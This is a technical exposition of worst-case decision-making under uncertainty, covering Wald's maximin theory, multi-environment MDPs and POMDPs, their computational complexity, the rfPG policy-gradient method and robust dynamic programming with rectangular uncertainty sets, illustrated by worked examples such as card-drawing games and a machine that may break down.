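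The link between priors and sensible policies goes beyond the worst case. Troffaes (2024), in *Decisions*, summarises a theorem that Wald published in 1939, omitting technical details, as saying that varying the prior over all possible distributions recovers all the undominated policies. U shows why lotteries matter here. No prior recommends U, because it always averages 3 and the best average never falls below 3.6. No deterministic policy dominates U, but the mixture with p = 0.2 does.

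The same game can describe an agent with partial knowledge of the probabilities, if the adversary may choose only priors that fit this knowledge. Troffaes gives the example of a company that believes demand will rise with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. New machinery yields a profit of 440 (in thousands of pounds) if demand rises and 260 if not, overtime yields 420 or 300, and doing nothing yields 370 either way. The worst case for both machinery and overtime is a probability of 0.5, where their expected profits are 350 and 360, so doing nothing has the highest guarantee. Raising the lower bound to 0.6 would narrow the adversary's options and give overtime the highest guarantee, 372, although the company would still have no single prior.

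### From Wald to decisions over many steps

Wald's first paper on the general decision problem appeared in 1939, eleven years after von Neumann's theorem. A University of St Andrews biography of Wald notes that the paper already contained the least favourable prior, and that opinions differ on how much his work in this area owed to von Neumann. By his own account, Wald recognised the connection with game theory in 1945.

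Von Neumann's theorem covered finitely many options, but statistical problems usually involve infinitely many possible distributions. An earlier version of Wald's general theory assumed that these distributions formed a compact set. This excludes, for example, the set of all normal distributions with variance 1, which is not compact because the mean can be arbitrarily large. Wald's article *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) dropped the assumption for discrete data and weakened it for continuous data. The maximin idea then spread well beyond statistics, and Sniedovich writes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that it plays a vital role in many disciplines.

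Wald's experimenter could gather data in several stages, but the observations only revealed a distribution that was already fixed. In a Markov decision process, actions also change the state and so affect what can happen later. Bordais and Raskin prove an equality of values for multi-environment MDPs, which have one set of states and actions and a finite set of possible transition functions. One of these functions applies throughout, but the agent isn't told which. They consider parity objectives, in which each state has a whole-number label and the agent wins if the highest label it meets infinitely often is even. For instance, "reach the goal" is a parity objective if the goal has label 2, all other states have label 1, and the agent can't leave the goal.

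The value of a policy in an environment is its probability of winning there. Bordais and Raskin prove that

sup_π minₑ V(π, e) = inf_ζ sup_π Σₑ ζ(e) V(π, e)

so the worst-case value equals the infimum, over all priors, of the best average-case value.

The proof starts with lotteries, in which the agent draws one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Because the class is finite, a standard extension of von Neumann's theorem gives the equality for these lotteries. The proof then replaces the lottery with a single policy that randomises at each step, using the same reweighting after each history as Alexander and colleagues. The environment's contribution to a history's probability cancels out of the weights, so the agent can compute them without knowing which environment it is in. The resulting policy wins as often as the lottery in every environment.

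Their card game illustrates the equality when the player sees only one card before guessing which type is more common. Naming the type on that card wins with probability 2/3 whichever type is more common. If the prior gives probability z to the first type being more common, always naming the first type wins with probability z, and always naming the second wins with probability 1 − z. The best average is the largest of these three probabilities. It is smallest, at 2/3, for every z from 1/3 to 2/3, so all these priors are least favourable. The worst-case value is also 2/3.

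With unlimited draws, both sides of the equation equal 1, but no policy attains this value, either in the worst case or on average under a prior that gives both types positive probability. The two values are equal even when neither side has a best policy. This equality can also be used to approximate the worst-case value from average-case values, as Bordais and Raskin's algorithm does.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the corresponding equality for finitely many MDPs with rewards summed over a fixed number of steps. They leave open whether it holds for certain infinite families of priors common in reinforcement learning.

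### When the order of moves matters

The two sides of the equation can differ if one player cannot randomise. In the example, the value depends on which players can randomise and who commits first.

| Who may randomise | Agent commits first | Adversary commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Only the agent | 3.6 | 4 |
| Only the adversary | 3 | 3.6 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the game generally has no value when the agent may use only deterministic policies. The third row is a small example, where the best deterministic guarantee is 3 but the best average is at least 3.6 under every prior.

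An agent can sometimes do as well without randomising its own choices. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, found conditions under which statisticians can eliminate randomisation, along with counterexamples for infinitely many distributions. For example, suppose that before acting the agent observes a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the same distribution in A and B. The deterministic policy "play S if the number is below 0.2, otherwise T" then guarantees 3.6.

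An agent that randomises but has no memory may guarantee less than it could with memory. Suppose that one environment gives a reward of 1 if the first two moves are both left, another gives 1 if both are right, and the agent cannot tell its first move from its second. If it goes left with probability p each time, its expected reward is p² in one environment and (1 − p)² in the other, so it can guarantee at most 1/4. Yet under any prior, either "always left" or "always right" has an expected reward of at least 1/2. The policies without memory do not form a convex set in the sense the theorem needs, because averaging the values of two such policies in each environment can give a pair of values that no policy without memory achieves. An agent with memory can guarantee an expected reward of 1/2 by flipping a fair coin at the start and going left on both moves if it lands heads and right on both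 if it lands tails.

Wald gives an example in which both sets are infinite and lotteries do not help. Each player names a positive integer, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Any lottery the agent uses puts nearly all its probability below some large number, and an adversary who names that number wins almost every time. The agent can do the same to any lottery the adversary uses. The agent's highest guarantee is therefore −1, while the lowest ceiling the adversary can impose is 1.

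Compact convex sets are not enough either, if the payoff jumps in the wrong place. In Sion's example, both players pick a number from 0 to 1. The agent earns 1 except in two cases, where it earns 0: the adversary picks 0 and the agent's number is below 1/2, or the adversary picks 1 and the agent's number is at least 1/2. Whatever number the agent picks, the adversary has a reply that reduces the payoff to 0, yet the agent can earn 1 against any number the adversary picks. The agent could guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by choosing 0 or 1 with a fair coin toss, but Sion's game allows only single numbers.

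Randomising helps the agent only if the adversary cannot see which policy is drawn. An adversary who knows only the weights, 0.2 and 0.8, cannot push the agent's average return below 3.6. One who also sees the drawn policy can choose B against S and A against T, so the agent gets 2 either way. Against such an adversary, a lottery guarantees only the average of its policies' separate guarantees, which cannot exceed the best of them. The agent's best choice is then U, which guarantees 3.

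Infra-Bayesianism allows for this possibility by treating the outcome of a random draw as an observation. Its policies are deterministic, but an action can be the choice of a probability distribution, in effect a random number generator. The next observation then includes the action the generator selected. This formulation covers generators that are insecure, biased or open to influence from the environment. A theory that takes randomised policies as basic assumes instead that the agent has a source of true randomness that the environment cannot reach.

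Suppose the running example also includes two environments that give the same rewards as A and B but tamper with the generator. The first makes the generator select T whenever T has positive probability, and the second does the same with S. The mixture with p = 0.2 earns 2 in each of these environments. The best guarantee falls from 3.6 to 3, which the agent gets by choosing U with certainty.

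## Finite sets of environments: deciding whether a good enough policy exists

A small linear program finds the best guarantee that S, T and U allow, which shows whether any policy meets a given threshold. The program needs one variable for each deterministic policy, and there are infinitely many of these if the agent can act indefinitely. An algorithm may still be able to decide whether a good enough policy exists, depending on what the agent observes and how exact the answer has to be.

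### One policy for several hidden environments

Raskin and Sankur (2014) introduced multi-environment MDPs in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. One of finitely many transition functions δ₁, …, δₖ applies throughout, but the agent isn't told which. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability δₑ(s, a, s′) in environment e. The agent sees the state at every step. Their example is a treatment guideline for two populations of patients who respond differently, when doctors cannot tell which population a patient belongs to. The guideline can base later steps on how the patient has responded so far.

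For an objective such as reaching a goal state, V(π, e) is the probability that policy π achieves it in environment e. Raskin and Sankur ask for one policy with

V(π, e) ≥ αₑ for every e

which is the threshold requirement with g(e) = αₑ. They work mainly with two environments, and later papers allow any finite number.

One could also treat the environment as a hidden part of the state. That gives a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only an observation that several states may share. But many questions about POMDPs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly for every input. Multi-environment MDPs avoid much of this difficulty because the hidden part never changes.

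van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, call these models a subclass of POMDPs. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, reject that description. A POMDP comes with a probability distribution over its starting states, so some deterministic policy is always as good as any randomised one. With an adversarial choice of environment the agent may have to randomise, as it does between S and T. The objection is correct for thresholds below 1. When the question is whether a policy can win with certainty, the two models agree, because a policy wins with probability 1 on average, under a prior that gives every environment some weight, only if it wins with probability 1 in each of them.

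### What memory adds

In an MDP with a single known environment, the best policy for reaching a goal can ignore the past, since the current state contains everything relevant. With several possible environments, the past gives evidence about which one the policy is in, because some transitions are more probable in one environment than in another.

Suppose the agent who must choose between S and T can first draw a card from a deck. In A, two thirds of the cards are of type 1, and in B, two thirds are of type 2. S has a high value in A, so the agent should play it only when the card is of type 1. If it plays S with probability x in that case, and T otherwise, its value is 2 + 16x/3 in A and 4 − 2x/3 in B. At x = 1/3 both equal about 3.78, compared with a guarantee of 3.6 without the card. With three draws, replacing the card each time, the agent can play S only when all three cards are of type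 1, which is eight times as probable in A as in B. Playing S with probability 9/11 in that case raises the guarantee to 3.94.

With more draws, the agent can bring the guarantee as close to 4 as it likes, but never exactly to 4. No policy can earn more than 4 in B, and to earn exactly 4 there, the agent must play T after every sequence of cards that can occur in B. The same sequences can occur in A, so the agent would always play T in A too and earn 2.

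In Bordais and Raskin's card game, the player draws from one of two such decks and then names the more common type. One draw guarantees 2/3. After three draws, the majority type is the right answer if all three cards are of the common type or exactly two are:

(2/3)³ + 3 · (2/3)² · (1/3) = 8/27 + 12/27 = 20/27 ≈ 0.74

The sum is the same for both decks, so it is also the guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the majority indicates the wrong deck after n draws is at most e^(−n/18), which falls below 1% at 83 draws. The chance is never zero, because either deck can produce any finite sequence of cards.

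The player can use fewer draws on average by using the cards drawn so far to decide when to stop. Suppose the player stops as soon as one type leads by k cards. Each card doubles the odds in favour of the deck that matches its type, so the player picks the right deck with probability 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ + 1), whichever deck it is. A lead of two gives 0.8 after 3.6 draws on average, slightly better than the 0.79 that five fixed draws give. A lead of seven gives more than 0.99 after about 21 draws on average. The policy only has to remember the current lead, which in this last case takes one of 13 values before the player stops.

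Similar environments take many more draws to tell apart. If the common type made up 51% of each deck instead of two thirds, the same inequality would guarantee 99% only after about 23,000 draws. For two environments, Raskin and Sankur prove an upper bound on memory that grows in a similar way. If policies can come arbitrarily close to certainty, then on the order of log(1/ε)/η² memory states are enough to come within ε of it, where η is the smallest positive difference between the two environments' transition probabilities.

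In some cases, the best possible policy needs infinite memory. Suppose that after each draw there is a small chance that the player must guess at once. The best policy is then never to guess voluntarily and, when forced, to name whichever type is ahead. The lead can grow without limit before it shrinks again, so a policy with finitely many memory states cannot track it in every game. Raskin and Sankur prove for a game of this kind that an unlimited counter does strictly better than any finite memory. They also prove that finite memory can come arbitrarily close, so the loss matters little in practice.

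### Certainty and near-certainty

Chatterjee and colleagues use two card games to show the difference between winning with probability 1 and winning with probability as close to 1 as the player likes. In the first, someone removes one card from a standard deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and shuffle it back in as often as they like, and must then name the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared always names the right one. Seeing all 51 takes about 230 looks on average and happens with probability 1. In the second game, someone instead adds a duplicate of one card, which the player must name. After many looks, the most frequent card is probably the duplicate, but no number of looks makes this certain.

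In the missing-card game, some transitions are impossible in some environments. Seeing the seven of hearts, for example, proves that it is not the missing card. In the duplicate-card game, every card can appear in every environment, so the cards seen give only statistical evidence.

Chatterjee and colleagues find a condition under which a single policy can win with probability 1 in every environment if each environment has its own policy that does so. Suppose there is a set W of states such that, in each environment, some policy wins with probability 1 from every state in W, using only actions that cannot lead out of W in any environment. The agent can then follow the first environment's policy for as many steps as W has states, then the second environment's policy, and so on in rotation. It stops rotating once it reaches a group of states in which the current policy would win by staying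 there forever. Following the wrong policy for a while only delays the agent, since it is still in W afterwards. The condition applies after the algorithm has dealt separately with transitions that rule out an environment, by solving the smaller problem that remains. The choice between Heaven and Hell fails this condition because a single step of the wrong policy cannot be undone.

### Bordais and Raskin's algorithm

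For thresholds below 1, Bordais and Raskin compute the best average under a given prior, then search over priors for the lowest such average, which equals the worst-case value. They use the prior only for this calculation, so it need not reflect what the agent believes.

If b(e) is the current weight on environment e, and action a leads from s to s′, the new weight is

b′(e) = b(e) · δₑ(s, a, s′) / Σ_f b(f) · δ_f(s, a, s′)

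where f runs over all environments. Suppose the weights on the two decks are 1/4 and 3/4, and the player draws a card of type 2. The odds in favour of the second deck double from 3:1 to 6:1, so the weights become 1/7 and 6/7. After a card of type 1 they would become 2/5 and 3/5.

The algorithm finds the best average to within γ for k environments. A step is "distinguishing" if its transition probabilities differ between environments.

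1. If only one environment has positive weight, solve it as an ordinary MDP.
2. If the smallest positive weight is at most γ/(3k), or the allowance of distinguishing steps has run out, transfer that weight to another environment. Then start again with one environment fewer and a fresh allowance.
3. Otherwise, consider every distinguishing step and every state it can lead to. Update the weights and run the algorithm from that state, with the allowance reduced by one. If the update rules an environment out altogether, the allowance starts afresh.
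4. Replace each distinguishing step by a lottery that wins outright with the probability just computed. All the remaining steps are the same in every environment, so the result is an ordinary MDP. Solve it.

With two decks and γ = 0.03, the cut-off is 0.005. If the weights start equal, a lead of eight cards reduces the less probable deck's weight to 1/257, or about 0.004, so the algorithm drops it and treats the deck as known from then on. Reaching that lead takes about 24 draws on average.

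Dropping an environment changes little because every success probability lies between 0 and 1. Moving weight w from one environment to another changes each policy's average success probability by at most w, so the best average also changes by at most w.

Bordais and Raskin's main technical result is that, whatever the policy, some weight very probably falls below the cut-off within a bounded number of distinguishing steps. In the card game, the logarithm (to base 2) of the odds in favour of the true deck rises by 1 with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3, so it gains 1/3 per draw on average. In general, the size of each gain depends on the policy's actions, and successive gains are not independent. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality therefore does not apply, so Bordais and Raskin adapt its proof.

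The length of that run explains how much memory the algorithm needs. If two environments differ only in the last binary digit of a probability, the number of steps needed to separate them can grow exponentially with the number of digits. The algorithm needs up to exponential memory if probabilities are written in binary, but only polynomial memory if they are written in unary, where a number's length is proportional to its size.

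The search over priors can use a grid, because nearby priors have similar best averages. For A and B, the lowest best average on a grid with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on A is 4, although the true minimum is 3.6, at a weight of 0.2. The nearest grid point is 0.05 away and the values range from 2 to 10, so the error can be at most 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is the actual error here. A fine enough grid makes the error as small as desired.

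### How hard the decision is

Complexity classes group problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with input size. Problems in P have algorithms that run in polynomial time. For problems in NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, however long the computation takes. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A PSPACE-complete problem therefore has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P equals PSPACE, which nobody has proved or ruled out.

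The first three rows below concern multi-environment MDPs, where the agent sees the state, but in the last row it sees only part of the state.

| Question | Several fixed environments | One POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can one policy reach the goal with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can policies win with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Is the best winning probability at least α, or at most α − ε? | in PSPACE (unary probabilities) or EXPSPACE | undecidable |
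| Can a policy earn an expected reward of t within a fixed number of steps? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The result in the first row is from van der Vegt and colleagues. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the second for parity objectives, which include reaching a goal. They also gave an algorithm for the third, but it needs doubly exponential memory, and Bordais and Raskin's algorithm improves on it. The result in the last row is from Brice and colleagues.

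For the third question, with α = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, an algorithm must answer yes for the card game with five draws, where the value is 0.79, and no for the game with one draw, where it is 0.67. Either answer is acceptable for the game with three draws, where the value is 0.74.

The first two problems, checking for certainty and near-certainty, are in P for any fixed number of environments. Thresholds below 1, such as 0.9, are harder. Raskin and Sankur prove that deciding whether some policy meets such a threshold is NP-hard, even with only two environments and no way to return to a state after leaving it.

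Deciding whether a good enough policy exists can also take much less memory than the policy itself needs. The policy may have to track which environments are still possible, and 20 environments have more than a million subsets. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that the memory a policy needs can grow exponentially with the number of environments, although their decision procedure uses only polynomial memory.

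The first three questions are easier than for POMDPs because the environment is fixed. An environment that the agent has ruled out stays ruled out, so the algorithms can recurse on smaller and smaller sets. In a general POMDP, the agent may know the state now and lose track of it one step later. Bordais and Raskin show that this is the essential difference. If the agent in a POMDP can never lose track of a state it has identified, the POMDP can be translated into a multi-environment MDP with a prior, though the translation may be exponentially larger.

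With partial observation and a fixed horizon, adding environments does not change the complexity class. Brice and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most n deterministic policies is enough for n environments, but writing down even one of these policies can take exponential space. Their procedure therefore guesses each policy one action at a time. Once it has guessed everything that follows a given observation, it keeps only the expected reward in each environment. At the end it has n lists of rewards and checks whether some mixture of them reaches the threshold in every environment.

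Brice and colleagues' practical solver instead builds up the achievable lists of rewards from short horizons to long ones, discarding dominated lists. In a robot navigation problem with 48 states and two possible starting states, it took 0.02 seconds for a horizon of two steps, while an earlier solver took 304 seconds. For six steps it took 914 seconds, and the earlier solver did not finish within an hour. The longest horizon the new solver handled in any test was seven steps.

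### When extra environments make planning harder

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a policy can earn a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps in every environment. In some special cases this is no harder than for a POMDP with a single environment, as the last row of the table might suggest, but in others it is much harder.

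| What the agent faces | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Fully visible state, uncertain labels | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Visible with a probability that varies by state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No observations at all | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Partial observation, nothing random | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| General partial observation | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

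In the second row, the environments have the same dynamics and rewards and differ only in how labels are assigned to states. Within each environment, every state always shows its own distinct label, but an agent that doesn't know the assignment can't tell which state a label stands for. Bovy and colleagues use this to reproduce the full difficulty of a POMDP.

The problems with no observations, or with nothing random, stay in NP because a hidden random choice among such environments gives another problem of the same kind. The best policy against any prior then has a short description, such as a list of actions when there are no observations. A max-min policy mixes at most n of these policies, so an algorithm can guess them and check the mixture with a linear program. Fully visible MDPs lack this property because an MDP with a hidden, randomly chosen transition function is no longer fully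 visible.

Limiting the agent's memory, which might be expected to simplify the search, can make it harder. Take the two environments that reward two moves to the left and two moves to the right, and let the agent know which move it is making but not remember the previous one. If it goes left with probability p on the first move and q on the second, it meets a threshold t when

pq ≥ t and (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ t

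The highest possible t is still 1/4, as it was when the agent could not tell its two moves apart. Finding such policies in general means solving systems of polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. This class of problems, written ∃ℝ, contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Bovy and colleagues prove that several problems about memory-limited policies are NP-complete with one environment and ∃ℝ-complete with several.

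Two memory states are enough to store the coin flip that guarantees 1/2 in this example. When there are no observations, the problem becomes NP-complete again if the policy has at least as many memory states as there are environments. If memory is limited to any fixed fraction of that number, such as 90%, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete. This threshold does not hold under general partial observation, where the agent may need all its memory to keep track of what it has seen.

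### Searching for a good policy without deciding whether one exists

Exact methods can handle short horizons or small models, but no exact method can exist for POMDPs without a fixed horizon. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) give up exactness in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* and search among finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory states. The current memory state and observation determine the probability of each action and of each next memory state.

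The rfPG method alternates between two steps. It finds the model in which the current controller does worst, then adjusts the controller's probabilities by ten small steps of gradient ascent to improve the value in that model.

The same alternation can be applied to S and T. Let p be the probability of S, so the values are 2 + 8p in A and 4 − 2p in B, and move p by 0.05 times the slope of the lower value. Starting at p = 0.5, B is worse and its slope is −2, so p falls to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the guarantee rises from 3 to 3.6. At 0.2 the two values are equal. If the next step uses B's slope again, p falls to 0.1 and the guarantee drops to 2.8. A is then worse, with a slope of 8, so p returns to 0.5. Because the guarantee can fall from one step to the next, rfPG uses shrinking steps and returns the best controller it has found.

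In this example, a suitable sequence of shrinking steps would always lead to 3.6. A controller with memory has a more complicated value function, and rfPG may settle on one that no small change improves, although a very different controller would do better. The search for the worst model is still exact, so if the returned controller's lowest value is above t, the user has a policy that meets the threshold. A lowest value below t does not show whether a better policy exists.

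Checking every model separately would be slow, so rfPG stores a transition only once if it is the same in many models. This allowed Galesloot and colleagues to handle the DPM benchmark, which has about 131,000 models. In a smaller example, a robot must cross a grid with a rock in one of three places. A controller optimised for one rock position hits the rock at least once on average in at least one other position. The controller rfPG found has two memory states and at most about a 2% chance of hitting the rock, wherever the rock is.

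Galesloot and colleagues compared rfPG with four baselines on six benchmarks, giving each method one hour. The baselines could not handle the full sets of models, so they trained on ten sampled models, but every method was scored on its worst case over the full set. The best baseline scored 36% below rfPG on DPM and about 20% below it on the other two benchmarks with thousands of models or more (about 6,000 and 12,000). When rfPG also trained on only ten models, its score on DPM fell by just 9%, so most of its lead there comes from the method itself rather than from seeing every model.

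rfPG compares less well with the baselines on the smaller sets. On a benchmark with 140 models, three of the four baselines scored up to 7% higher than rfPG. On another with 1,600 models, a baseline scored 10% higher than rfPG, and rfPG trained on ten models scored 23% higher than rfPG trained on all of them. Training on more models evidently doesn't always help within an hour.

Galesloot and colleagues also tested whether searching for the worst model is worth the effort by instead choosing a model at random before each round of improvement. With 140 models, random choice did almost as well. On DPM, which has 131,000 models, it gave much lower guarantees that fluctuated widely during training, because a random draw seldom finds the models on which the policy does worst. All these tests used simulated problems with discrete states. In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across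 many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot notes that real deployments would also have to handle continuous states.

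## Robust dynamic programming and training against an adversary

The methods for finite sets need a list of the possible environments, but often the unknown is a number that could lie anywhere in a range, such as a machine's probability of breaking down, which might be between 0 and 0.4. A robust MDP covers such cases by giving each state and action a set of possible transition distributions instead of a single one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the model back to 1973. It became an active field after 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published ways to solve it by dynamic programming. This method computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

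### The robust Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s, where a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size and the discount factor γ is below 1. In an ordinary MDP, v solves the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The sum runs over next states s′. The robust version puts a minimum in front of it:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

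The minimum is over every distribution of the next state that the agent considers possible after action a in state s. Each state's value is therefore the best action's reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the worst of these distributions.

Taking the minimum separately at each state needs a justification, because an adversary who wants to hurt the agent has to pick transition probabilities for all states together. Two facts supply it. The equation for state s contains only the probabilities of moves out of s. And since probabilities are never negative, lowering the value of one state cannot raise the value of any other. The adversary therefore loses nothing by making each state as bad as possible on its own, provided that the set allows all these choices at once. That proviso is rectangularity. If f depends only on the probabilities P₁ at one state and g only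 on P₂ at another, then

min [ f(P₁) + g(P₂) ] = min f(P₁) + min g(P₂)

whenever P₁ and P₂ can vary independently. If choosing P₁ restricts P₂, the left side can be larger. For a fixed policy, as Grand-Clément points out, the adversary's problem is itself an ordinary MDP, whose actions are the transition probabilities.

The equation above assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem introduced a weaker assumption in 2013, under which the adversary chooses once for each state, before the agent draws its action. If the running example is treated as a single state, this raises the best guarantee from 3 to 3.6, because the adversary no longer sees the agent's random draw. The agent may therefore have to randomise, so the maximum in the equation runs over lotteries instead of single actions.

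The robust equation has exactly one solution. Suppose two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state. For any action and any distribution, the expected next values then differ by at most d, or γd after discounting. Taking the minimum and the maximum doesn't increase this bound, because changing each number in a set by at most γd changes the lowest and highest by at most γd. One update therefore shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most γ times its size. There can't be two different solutions, because an update leaves each solution unchanged and so can't shrink the gap between them.

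The same argument gives an algorithm called robust value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right side of the equation. The error after t rounds is at most γᵗ times the initial error. Ten rounds reduce the error at least a thousandfold when γ = 0.5, but the same reduction can take 688 rounds when γ = 0.99.

### A machine that may break down

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running it fast earns 10 and breaks it with probability p, which lies between 0 and 0.4, with a best estimate of 0.2. Running it slowly earns 8.5 and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. The discount factor is 0.5.

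Let w and b be the current estimates of the value of a working and a broken machine. Running a working machine slowly is worth 8.5 + 0.5w. Running it fast is worth 10 + 0.5[(1 − p)w + pb], where p is the probability that it breaks. Since a broken machine is worth less than a working one, the worst p is 0.4. The nominal model uses p = 0.2. The worst-case and nominal calculations both start with w = b = 0.

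| Round | Fast, p = 0.4 | Slow | Robust value, working | Robust value, broken | Nominal value, working | Nominal value, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 15.05 | 15.25 | 15.25 | 6.75 | 16.1 | 7 |
| Limit | 16.8 | 17 | 17 | 8.5 | 18.2 | 9.1 |

The first round does not take the future into account, so running fast comes out better. From the second round on, running slowly comes out better in the robust calculation, while running fast still does in the nominal one.

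Always running slowly earns 17 whatever p is. Always running fast earns 20 if p = 0, 18.2 if p = 0.2 and 16.7 if p = 0.4. Running slowly, the robust policy, earns about 0.3 more in the worst case and about 1.2 less if the best estimate of p is right. Running fast is better for every p below about 0.35, so the choice depends on how plausible one finds values near the top of the interval.

An agent with memory could run the machine fast for a while to estimate p. This cannot raise the guarantee, because p = 0.4 is one of the possible environments and no policy earns more than 17 there.

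In practice, the interval usually comes from data, as a set of models close to an estimate. If this set contains the true transition probabilities with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its computed value with probability 95% or more.

### Worst cases that no single environment contains

Rectangularity is harmless in the machine example, where only one number is unknown, but it causes problems when the same unknown affects several states. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the game ends after one step. In state 1 the agent has no real choice and receives 1 with probability 1 − p. In state 2 the agent can take a bet that wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, or decline it and receive 0. The unknown p is the same in both states and can be anything from 0 to 1.

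If the agent bets with probability β in state 2, its expected reward is

½(1 − p) + ½β(2p − 1)

At β = ½ the terms with p cancel, so the agent gets ¼ in every environment. The bet insures the agent because it pays off exactly when state 1 does not.

A rectangular version lets the adversary set p = 1 in state 1 and p = 0 in state 2, although no environment in the class combines the two. The first state then yields nothing and the bet always loses, so the agent's best choice is to decline, with a guarantee of 0. This guarantee is valid because the larger set contains every environment in the class. But declining earns ½(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 1 even within the original class, so the rectangular version leads the agent to reject a policy that guarantees ¼.

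The Bellman equation cannot solve this case, however it is applied, because it gives state 2 a single value and a single best lottery regardless of how the agent might have got there. An agent that is certain to start in state 2 should decline, while one that might have started in state 1 should bet half the time. An agent that recalculates its worst case on arriving in state 2 will therefore abandon the hedge it planned.

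Grand-Clément proves that this limit is general. The result concerns the robust equation in which the adversary chooses once per state and the agent may randomise. This equation gives the correct max-min value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the set, with all mixtures of its members added, is rectangular by state. If the set lacks this property, the equation fails for some rewards, though it may still work for others.

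### Fixed and changing transition probabilities

Rectangularity can also be described in terms of an adversary that may choose new transition probabilities at every step. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary sees the current state before choosing, the best guarantee is the value that the robust equation gives for the smallest state-rectangular set containing the original set. If it also sees the agent's action, the same holds for the smallest containing set that allows a separate choice for each state and action. Applying robust dynamic programming when the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed therefore amounts to letting them change at every step.

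The difference can be large. Consider two states and an agent with no choices, which earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. From either state, it moves to the first state with probability λ and to the second with probability 1 − λ. It starts in the first state, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the most it could earn is 10. If λ is fixed, the worst λ is about 0.47, and the agent still earns about 5. If λ can change at each step, the adversary alternates between 0 and 1, so the agent never stays where it is and earns nothing.

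A fixed unknown also lets the agent learn. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons at every step, and one button always gives a reward of 1 while the other always gives 0. With the same discount factor, an agent that always presses at random earns 5. An agent that presses at random once and then keeps pressing the button it knows is good earns 9.5. If the adversary can swap the buttons before every press, the agent can again guarantee only 5, as with the changing coins. If the adversary can swap them after seeing which one the agent is about to press, the guarantee is 0.

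Learning can fail to improve the worst case even when the environment is fixed. If the class also contains the environment in which both buttons pay half the time, no policy can guarantee more than 5, because every policy earns 5 there. Convex sets always contain such intermediate environments. This is why, for a convex set that is rectangular by state, some policy without memory does as well in the worst case as any policy with memory. The theorem simplifies computation, but its conclusion can depend on intermediate environments that nobody thought plausible.

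### When the adversary's choices are linked

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that if we keep the set as it is and give up the Bellman equation, the problem is intractable in general. Even computing the worst case of one given policy can be NP-hard.

Grand-Clément explains why with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from a well-known NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a map of n towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The towns become states, and one of them is the agent's home. The agent has no choices, starts at home and earns 1 every time it is there. The adversary chooses the probability that the agent takes each road out of a town, but the probabilities of entering each town must also sum to 1. This condition links the states and ensures that the agent returns home after at most n steps on average. To hurt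 the agent most, the adversary must make every return take exactly n steps, which is possible only if the round trip exists. The agent's worst-case value is then 1/(1 − γⁿ), and otherwise it is higher. With five towns and γ = 0.9, deciding whether the worst-case value is as low as 2.44 therefore also decides whether the round trip exists.

Grand-Clément shows, using a proof found with OpenAI's ChatGPT, that the problem stays NP-hard even with much simpler links, where one unknown distribution governs every move, whatever the state and action. λ played the same role above. The problem becomes easy again if rewards do not depend on the next state. The adversary then faces no trade-off between states, because making low-value states more likely hurts the agent equally wherever it is.

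*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that with only two possible sets of transition probabilities, you can evaluate a policy by solving two systems of linear equations. Finding the best policy is still hard, as it was for two hidden environments.

| Adversary's choices | Evaluating a policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each state and action | fast | fast, without randomising |
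| Separate for each state, convex set | fast | fast, may need randomising |
| Linked, two environments | fast | NP-hard |
| Linked, general convex set | NP-hard | NP-hard |

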